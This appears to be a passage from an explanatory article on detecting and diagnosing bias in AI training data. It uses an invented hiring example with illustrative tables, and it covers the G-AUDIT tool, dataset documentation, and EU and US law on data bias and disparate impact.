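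This reasoning depends entirely on the assumption about work histories. If B's members mostly worked at small firms that taught them less, 48% and 12% could be correct. The data can rule out some combinations of assumptions, but several others may fit it equally well. The employer also can't be sure that B's records are the wrong ones, since assessors who were too generous to A would also create a gap.

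### Is the gap larger than chance?

With 1,000 records from each group, chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 20 points. An employer with records on only 20 members of B, six of them qualified, should be less confident in ruling out chance. Even if half of B were qualified, a random sample of 20 would include six or fewer qualified people about 6% of the time.

Ferrara shows that when standard fairness measures flag violations in small groups, the violations are often essentially noise, especially when auditors combine race, gender and age. The same measures miss real disparities in larger groups because auditors compare every gap with one fixed threshold. Ferrara's alternative adapts the test to group size and calculates the smallest disparity it could detect. If a group is too small for the test to detect a gap that matters, finding no gap is little evidence that none exists.

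### Who is in the data

The first check on the data itself is to compare its makeup with that of the target population, which requires a census, a register or some other outside count. *AI in imaging* cites such a comparison for UK Biobank, a large British health database. Participants were older, more often female and from less deprived areas than people who did not take part.

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* adds that developers can compare parts of a data set with the whole. Some differences are expected, since diagnoses may vary with patients' age. But if older patients' slides mostly come from one scanner, there was probably a problem with how the slides were collected.

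Suppose a public register lists all 1,000 members of B and their past jobs. If people are missing from the employer's data, it will include only 714 of them, and 38% of those will have a strong work history, compared with 50% in the register. If the labels are wrong, the data will match the register, and both will show a strong history for 50%. If schooling was unequal, the data will also match the register, but both will show a strong history for only 17%.

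As the vaccination surveys showed, a match on recorded features doesn't prove that a sample is sound. To rule out selection on the outcome itself, the employer needs the small random sample of B described earlier.

The next check is to plot a learning curve for each group. Gulamali and colleagues' tool, AEquity, relies on such curves. If the error for B is still falling when the data runs out, more records should help. In all three of the employer's cases, the curve would level off early, because several hundred records are plenty for a model with one feature. That rules out a shortage of examples but doesn't distinguish between the three causes.

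### Whether the labels are right

*State of abdominal CT datasets*, a review, found selection bias in 57% of the datasets it rated and labelling bias in 5.3%. It concluded that inconsistent annotation is a comparatively minor concern. But consistent labels can still be wrong, as the grading of arthritic knees showed.

The employer can test its labels with the reassessment described earlier, in which new assessors examine 200 randomly chosen members of B who were recorded as unqualified. The assessors shouldn't know the old ratings or, if possible, anyone's group. They should also examine people recorded as qualified, and members of A, because the labels can be wrong in either direction.

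About 57 of the 200 will turn out to be qualified if the labels are wrong, and none in the other two cases. The result can also fall between these. If 29 are qualified, for example, the employer can estimate that its assessors overlooked about 100 people and that B's true share is 40%, give or take about 3 points. Wrong labels would then explain half the gap, and the employer would have to find another cause for the rest.

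Reassessment can't correct a definition of "qualified" that has little to do with the job, and it covers only people in the data.

The employer can also test the labels by tracing the people it turned down. If 29 of 100 rejected members of B were soon doing the same job well for other firms, that would support the result of the reassessment. A low number would be harder to interpret, because the other firms may have been prejudiced too.

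When a label exists only for people who were accepted, as with loan repayment, following up may require approving some people at random. Lee and colleagues warn that this could breach European non-discrimination law, because two applicants with similar records may get different decisions. They think the risk is greatest when each decision matters a lot or when there are few decisions to learn from. In one simulation they cite, policies with some randomness did not overtake a fixed rule until the 50th round.

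### Why the groups might really differ

If these checks reveal no fault, the groups probably differ in the quality the employer measured. Finding out why requires different evidence, such as school budgets, records of past exclusion, or a comparison of people from similar backgrounds who had different opportunities.

The employer could look at the few members of B who went to schools as good as A's. The table gives invented results for this check, in the last row, and for the other checks.

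| Check on group B | People missing | Labels wrong | Schooling unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members in the data, out of 1,000 on the register | 714 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strong history, data against register | 38% against 50% | 50% against 50% | 17% against 17% |
| Found qualified, of 200 recorded as unqualified | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| Found doing the job elsewhere, of 100 turned down | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| Recorded as qualified, among those from good schools | 30% | 30% | 50% |

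The 50% in the last column suggests that schooling caused the gap, but families who got their children into better schools may have had more money or more time to help. Data from a school that chose its pupils by lottery would be stronger evidence, though it would not show whether the difference is unjust.

### A tool from Johns Hopkins and the FDA

Software can do part of this work. G-AUDIT, which Johns Hopkins University researchers developed with the US Food and Drug Administration, searches medical data for irrelevant clues that a model could use in place of signs of disease. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of skin photographs from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic's photographs often include a ruler, so a model may learn to associate rulers with cancer and then fail on photographs from a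 patient's phone.

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe how the tool works. For each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a picture, it calculates two quantities. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, expressed as mutual information:

utility = H(label) − H(label, given the attribute)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Detectability is how well a model can infer the attribute from the picture, text or measurements. To estimate it, the researchers train a model to predict the attribute and test it on unseen cases. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), handled only images.

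These are some of the results for 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The height of a picture has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic the picture came from. The model could still infer the original height after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. To estimate the possible damage, they added an artificial mark that was as useful as height for predicting the diagnosis, trained a model, and tested it on images where the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis. In this worst case, the model's chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one fell by about 20 percentage points.

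In 5,201 extracts from medical records, labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty was more useful than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. But about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black and all the obstetric patients were women, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

Drenkow and colleagues stress that experts must judge what the tool flags, because an attribute that really does affect the disease will also score high. The tool also has a narrower purpose than the phrase "hidden bias" suggests. A utility of zero for skin colour means that colour gives no information about the label in this data set, but the data set may still have too few pictures of dark skin. The calculation uses the recorded labels, so it can't show whether they are right. In the employer's table, group membership has a utility of about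 0.03 bits (before the tool's adjustments) whether people are missing, labels are wrong or schooling was unequal.

### Documentation

Many of these checks would be easier if the people who made a data set had written down how they did it. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every data set come with answers to a standard list of questions, much as electronic components come with a sheet of specifications. The questions cover the data set's purpose, whom it includes, how its makers collected and labelled the data, and which uses it suits.

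STANDING Together, an international initiative on health data, published more specific recommendations in 2024. It asks the makers of a data set to report which groups it includes or leaves out, how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity, and what biases they know of. It also asks developers to identify the groups most at risk of harm and report how well their system works for those groups. *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets* (Galanty, Luitse and colleagues, 2024) uses a tool called BEAMRAD to examine how well existing public medical data sets are documented.

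A datasheet for the employer's records could reveal that recruiters advertised only at certain colleges, or that assessors saw candidates' names. Either fact would suggest which check to run first. But a datasheet contains only what its writers noticed, and assessors who underrate B are unlikely to report it.

### What European law requires

Article 10 of the AI Act regulates the data used to train and test "high-risk" systems, which include those for hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" and complete for its purpose. Its statistical properties must also suit the people on whom the system will be used.

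Under the Act, developers must set out their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", such as an assumption that spending reflects need. They must also examine the data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs. This happens when arrest records determine where police patrol, and so where they make the next arrests. Developers must take measures against any biases they find.

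The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept those requirements but postponed them. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The preamble attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

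The Omnibus also changed the rules on using sensitive data to look for bias. An employer can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as a special category, along with health and political opinions. (Sex and age are not special categories.) The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the text, shows that the old permission in Article 10 has moved to a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers and developers of systems that are not high-risk. They may use such data only if:

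- the check is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough;
- they restrict access, keep records of why they needed the data, and do not pass it to anyone else;
- they delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends.

This is allowed but not required for deployers and for systems that are not high-risk. The European Union's data protection bodies had urged in January 2026 that such use remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The ban on passing the data on could make it hard for a firm to have an outside auditor do the check.

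Article 10's requirements on representativeness and errors do not seem to cover accurate records of an unjust society. If B had worse schools, the employer's table would be representative and free of errors, and raising B's figure to 50% would introduce errors. The duty to examine data for bias is broader, because it depends on the likely effects of the bias, not its origin. Under European law, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough justification. The Act's preamble also mentions historical data as a source of bias. The better reading is therefore that developers have to look for accurate records that would lead to unlawful results. The Act doesn't specify what share the data should show instead, and an employer with a good reason to require the skill may not have to change anything.

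### American law

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 10. Its main legal tool against unintended discrimination is the principle of disparate impact, which was the basis of the Duke Power ruling and which Congress wrote into employment law in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. That December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds. Workers can still sue employers themselves, because an executive order can't repeal a statute.

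States have gone in different directions:

- Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups.
- California's employment regulations, in effect since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias.
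- Texas bans AI systems that someone develops or deploys with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under its law, in effect since January 2026, a disparate impact is not enough to prove intent.

New York City also requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools independently audited each year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If the employer in the example hired everyone recorded as qualified, B's rate would be 60% of A's in all three cases, so the audit would show the disparity but not its cause. These rules mostly concern decisions, not the quality of training data. They may not last, since another executive order, issued in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

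### Who can run which check

| Check | Who is best placed to run it |
|---|---|
| Comparing the data with the target population | The developer, using the deployer's knowledge of its users |
| Plotting error as records increase | The developer, who can retrain the model |
| Reassessing labels | Data sources or annotation firms that still have the original cases |
| Following up people turned down | The deployer, who makes the decisions |
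| Researching causes | Public bodies and independent researchers |

A hospital or employer that buys a system may never see the training data. It can ask for the documentation and compare the groups described there with its own patients or applicants. It can also gather a few hundred of its own recent cases, have experts label them carefully, and count the system's errors for each group. This shows how well the system works locally, regardless of its training data.

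Another test is to change only the person's group in a case. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment by Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang, who gave 120 real emergency cases to 20 teams of language models. Copies of each case differed only in a word for the patient's race. In 57 of 60 runs, the teams treated the Black patients as more urgent, and in the other three there was no difference. The test shows that the word affected the decision, but not whether the cause was distorted text, accurate records of sicker patients or later training. It would also miss a model that isn't given anyone's group but relies on savings or an address.

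For systems that rank people, Ferrara offers a test that needs only the applicants' features, their groups and the final ranking. It checks whether the ranking still depends on group after the auditor allows for legitimate features. In the example, if people were missing from the data or labels were wrong, a model that uses group membership would rank B's strong candidates below A's, and the test could detect this. If schooling was unequal, candidates with the same work history would rank equally and the model would pass. As with the employer's own table, the test helps identify the cause only if a work history means the same in both groups.

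A deployer that finds more errors for one group can change the cut-off, have people review the refusals or stop using the system, even if it doesn't know the cause. Repairing the data is harder because the supplier has to know whether to add people who are missing from it or correct the labels.
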